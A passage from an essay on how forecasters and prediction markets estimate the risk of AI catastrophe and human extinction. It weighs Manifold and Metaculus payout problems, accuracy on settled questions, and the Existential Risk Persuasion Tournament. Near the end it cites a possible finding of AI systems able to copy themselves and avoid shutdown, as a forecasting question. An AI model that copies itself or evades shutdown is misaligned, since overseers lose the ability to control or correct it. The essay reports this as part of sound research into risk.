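2. Superintelligence follows within three years: 48%.
3. The transition is negative: 50%.
4. An AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of people: 75%.
5. Humanity goes extinct after a fall of that size: 40%.

The product is 3.6%. He thought the true figure should be much higher because the steps are correlated, since superintelligence probably follows quickly if weak AGI comes early. That is a fair point about the first two steps, but the third is weaker because a negative transition need not involve a catastrophe.

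### Why nobody can collect on extinction

YES shares on extinction by 2100 pay out only if the buyer is dead, whereas NO shares pay out in every future where anyone can spend the mana. A trader who cared only about spendable mana would never hold YES to the end, whatever they believed, and this pushes the price down. For example, someone who thinks extinction has a 30% chance should buy YES at M0.14 in an ordinary market, but here such a trader would have no reason to hold the shares to the end.

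The price still doesn't fall to zero, because NO is also a poor investment. A NO share bought at M0.86 pays M1 after about 74 years, a return of roughly 0.2% a year. Scrooge McDuck, who runs AI-risk markets on Manifold, argues in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that NO holders can earn more elsewhere and that extinction prices "trade more like opinion polls". A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* calls such markets "mana-weighted polls". That seems right, and it means users with more mana have more influence on the price.

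The market on extinction before 2030 is an exception because it counts only biological humans. If everyone had uploaded their minds to computers by then, YES holders could in theory still collect.

Yudkowsky tried to get around the problem by setting his 2030 market to cancel in 2027 and return everyone's mana. Until then, any profit or loss counts towards a trader's current wealth. For example, someone can buy 100 YES shares at M0.13 for about M13. If the price rises to M0.20, they can sell the shares for about M20 and use the extra M7 for other bets. So worried traders have a reason to buy YES, and sceptics lose the reward for holding NO until 2030.

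The drawback is that traders are now betting on what other traders will think. The market will never resolve based on whether humanity survived to 2030, so no final outcome pushes the price towards the truth. Randall's market does resolve on the real outcome, but only traders who bet on survival could collect their winnings. This difference may explain part of the gap between 13% and 5%. Yudkowsky's market may also attract people who share his views, who could be better informed or just more pessimistic.

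Paying the pessimist first is a cleaner solution. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI had not ended the world before 2030 (Caplan 2017). Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he thinks the chance of doom is above 50%. But the bet is also a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and someone who needed a loan might accept those terms without believing in doom at all. The lender must also trust the borrower to repay years later, which is hard to arrange among strangers on a website.

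Scrooge McDuck instead asked about disasters that would leave traders alive. His markets ask whether AI will kill at least 1,000 people, 10,000 people and so on before 2029. He expects these deaths to follow a power law, as deaths from plagues and wars do, with larger disasters steadily rarer than smaller ones. If so, prices for the smaller disasters would help people estimate the probability of larger ones. In early 2025, though, most of these markets had fewer than 15 traders, and the price was 56% for at least 10,000 deaths but 55% for at least 1,000. These prices can't both be right, because 10,000 deaths would also count as at least 1,000.

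Yudkowsky raised a deeper objection to this approach in a comment on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which had seven traders and a price of 5%. He wrote that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. If he is right, few AI disasters would fall between that threshold and extinction, and markets on survivable disasters would leave out most of the danger.

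Metaculus avoids the long-wait problem, but its forecasters still can't collect rewards if humanity goes extinct. This hardly matters for the Ragnarök questions, because few people care about points awarded in 2100 and some people would survive a near-extinction anyway. It matters more for the question about extinction five years after AGI, which closes in 2036. If humanity survives, someone who honestly forecast 7% throughout would earn a Baseline score of about 90, while someone who entered 0.1% would earn almost 100. The difference of about ten points is a small but constant incentive to forecast lower. It could have kept the forecast too low all along, but it can't easily explain the fall from 7% to 2%, because it was there from the start.

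## How reliable the forecasts are

### Accuracy on settled questions

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Calibration alone isn't worth much, since someone can achieve it by giving every question the same average rate. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

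where p is the probability of yes, and the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time earns exactly 0.25.

By Brier score, where lower is better, Metaculus forecasts well in general but only modestly on AI. In March 2023, according to *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*, the community prediction averaged 0.126 across all questions and 0.237 on AI questions. Entering 36.5% on every AI question would have scored slightly better, at about 0.232, but choosing that number would have required hindsight.

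Metaculus replied with a wider set of 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, on which the community prediction scored 0.207. Its analysts calculated that perfectly calibrated forecasts would have scored worse than that nearly a quarter of the time, because so many of the probabilities were close to 50%. So the forecasts may well be calibrated, but they aren't very informative. A calibrated forecaster who only answered 29% or 71% would score about the same.

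The track-record-weighted prediction did better on those 64 questions, with a score of 0.182. This is some reason to prefer the weighted Ragnarök figures, which were much lower than the community ones. But on 88 AI questions about dates and quantities, the weighted prediction did slightly worse. The community was overconfident on its biggest misses, and extremising increased that overconfidence.

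In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Javier Prieto (2023) checked whether forecasters erred in a consistent direction on 69 resolved questions from a tournament with cash prizes. They had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in supercomputing and in the number of AI papers. Their average log score was 0.70, against 2.17 for comparable questions across the site (higher is better). The comparison is a little harsh because many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for Metaculus.

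Manifold's accuracy on ordinary markets would be a poor guide to its accuracy on extinction markets, because nobody could collect winnings from a correct YES bet. Samotsvety has won forecasting competitions, but it warns that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months. Its forecasts of AI takeover by 2100 extend almost eighty years ahead.

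### Questions that take decades to settle

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for old forecasts covering ten years or more to see how accurate they had been, but he could learn very little. Many were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare their forecasts with. Metaculus has fixed some of these problems by writing resolution criteria in advance and collecting probabilities, but its questions about 2100 have not been resolved yet.

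The best evidence Muehlhauser found came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' political and economic forecasts. Their accuracy fell towards chance on questions that were mostly about events three to five years away, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which identified the original superforecasters, mostly used questions that resolved within six months.

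In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav tested Metaculus using nearly 50,000 readings of the community prediction on resolved yes-or-no questions. The correlation between a forecast's error and the time left until resolution was only 0.02. Taken at face value, this suggests that people forecast events years away about as accurately as events next month.

But people ask different kinds of questions about the distant future than about the near future. For example, it is easier to forecast whether a stable country will still exist in ten years than whether its currency will rise next week. When niplav compared readings on the same question, the later ones were generally more accurate, as expected. The data could not show how far ahead forecasts remain better than chance. One method of fitting a curve to all the Metaculus readings gave 3.6 years, and another gave one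 day.

The sample is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because each question contributed many readings of the same slowly moving median, and no forecast extended more than ten years ahead. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* notes that in March 2023 Metaculus had only eight resolved questions with forecasts from five years before resolution that could be scored. The community prediction's average Brier score on them was 0.278, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time.

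*Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, a follow-up to niplav's work, covers 798 Metaculus questions. Forecasts made less than a year ahead were well calibrated, but at longer ranges events happened less often than forecasters expected. If the same bias affects questions about catastrophe, the true risks are lower than the forecasts.

Applying that correction mechanically would be a mistake, though. The same analysis fits a formula to forecasts on another site, PredictionBook, that looked more than five years ahead. The formula multiplies the forecast by 0.86 and subtracts 11 percentage points, which would turn a 12% risk of catastrophe into slightly less than zero. It comes from ordinary questions, and its author did not intend it for adjusting forecasts.

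Small probabilities are hard to check even when questions resolve. Suppose forecasters give a 2% chance to each of 50 unrelated events, and none of them happens. That result had a 36% chance if the forecasts were right, and a 78% chance if the true probability of each event was only 0.5%. So 50 settled questions would be weak evidence about whether the forecasts were four times too high.

### Whether the forecasts fit together

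Although forecasts about 2100 can't be scored yet, we can check whether they are consistent with each other. The most popular extinction question on Metaculus is *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017). In November 2025, its community prediction was 1%, from about 1,700 forecasters.

In 2022 Metaculus opened a question on how the existential risk from AGI varies with the date AGI arrives, and forecasters thought AGI would be far more dangerous if it came soon. Their risk estimates fell from 50% for the earliest arrival dates to 15% for the latest. Calculating an overall risk also requires a probability for each arrival period, so the table below uses Samotsvety's AGI forecasts from January 2023, with rough interpolations for 2040 and 2060. The result is only an illustration, because Metaculus users may expect different dates and mean something different by AGI.

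| AGI arrives | Assumed chance | Existential risk if it arrives then | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 31% | 50% | 15.5% |
| 2030–2039 | 18% | 28% | 5.0% |
| 2040–2059 | 18% | 16% | 2.9% |
| 2060–2099 | 14% | 15% | 2.1% |
| Not by 2100 | 19% | – | – |
| Total | 100% | – | about 26% |

With a much slower timeline, in which the chances of AGI arriving in the four periods are 5%, 10%, 20% and 25%, the total risk is about 12%. The lowest of the four conditional risks is 15%, so the total could fall to 1% only if the chance of AGI by 2100 were below 7%.

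This would contradict the extinction forecast on almost any view of when AGI will arrive if "existential" meant extinction by 2100. Under the usual, broader definition, both forecasts could be right, but with the 26% total, that would require that at most about one in 26 existential catastrophes kill everyone by 2100.

One reader interprets the arrival-time question as being about AGI killing more than 95% of people. Metaculus forecasters give a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years of a population fall of that size, though only 44 people have answered. Multiplying 22% by the 26% total gives an extinction risk of about 6%, and using the slower spread gives about 3%. Both are above 1%, but 3% is close enough to 1% that ordinary disagreement between forecasters could explain the difference.

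Inconsistencies like these may arise because different people answer different questions, as with the Ragnarök series. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to seek out a question about AGI, and each forecaster's own answers might be consistent. Medians can also break the rules of probability even when every individual's forecasts follow them. The conflict therefore reflects less badly on individual forecasters, but anyone who wants a single number from Metaculus still has to decide which group of forecasters to believe. Some readers decide to trust their own estimates instead.

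### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked all participants in its 2022 tournament the same questions, so differences in wording cannot explain the differences between groups. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2%, while AI experts put it at 12%. The relative gap was larger for extinction, with medians of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute.

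The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for questions beyond 2030 it rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. Those who did this best gave lower risks. The median for AI catastrophe was 3% among the top fifth of experts, compared with 12% among all experts, although the top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters did better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other, so their success may reflect familiarity with each other's views more than insight into the future.

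The tournament also paid people for writing persuasive arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, "neither side materially moved the other's views". The disagreement might be very deep, but the format also made persuasion harder. In the discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants complained about slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates. One said they often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten their own reasoning by the time it came. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

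Selection also affected the tournament. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts' higher figures partly reflect which experts chose to spend months debating existential risk.

In a separate survey of the public, the institute got answers about a million times lower when it asked for the risk of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of as a percentage. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect experts and superforecasters much less, because they have more settled views or more practice with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect would matter for forecasts this low. Anyone who believes the risk is one in a million also has to overstate it on Metaculus, where the lowest possible forecast is 0.1%.

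By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The participants had badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off than the others. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
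|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU, a test across many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one success than to four. If they were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The superforecasters did better on other questions, and over all 38, which included climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

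Some later forecasts of AI progress were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts with that year's results. The median forecast was about right on tests of research engineering and advanced mathematics, and fairly close on two tests of software and computer use. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Forecasters may be getting better at predicting benchmark scores, but accurate forecasts of those scores don't show how dangerous the systems will be.

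To test whether short-term accuracy should affect views of long-term risk, the institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions with their forecasts of various risks by 2100. The correlation was close to zero, so the most accurate people were about as worried as everyone else. Most of the questions had little to do with AI, so the result doesn't rule out a link between skill at forecasting AI and views about its dangers. For now, the experts' better results on AI are a modest reason to take their higher risk estimates more seriously, mainly because they expected the technology to advance faster.

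### Searching for questions that would settle the disagreement

Better-chosen questions might show who is right about AI risk, even if general accuracy doesn't. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters about events that would change their minds about extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and compared some of them with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

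Eight superforecasters estimated how much each answer would change their forecast of extinction, and the researchers weighted each change by how likely it was. A score of 100% would mean a question was as informative as learning whether AI will cause extinction. The best platform question scored 0.28%. The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and people responding ineffectually, scored 6.34%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Eight forecasters is a small sample, but the low scores make sense because people usually forecast questions that interest them, and a new benchmark record may be only weak evidence about extinction.

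In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were very concerned about it. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, while the concerned participants were experts the institute found through the funder Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community. The institute chose people who strongly disagreed, so the gap between the two groups is wider than is typical. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

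The sceptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%.

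The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, whereas the sceptics' median date was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of severe harm to humanity from AI, including large falls in population or wellbeing, and the sceptics gave 30%. Many of the sceptics therefore thought that AI could go very badly, but much later than the concerned group expected.

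Participants also searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the strongest was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger, and the concerned group would be reassured if years of progress produced none. The participants' forecasts implied that one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 out of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair of participants.
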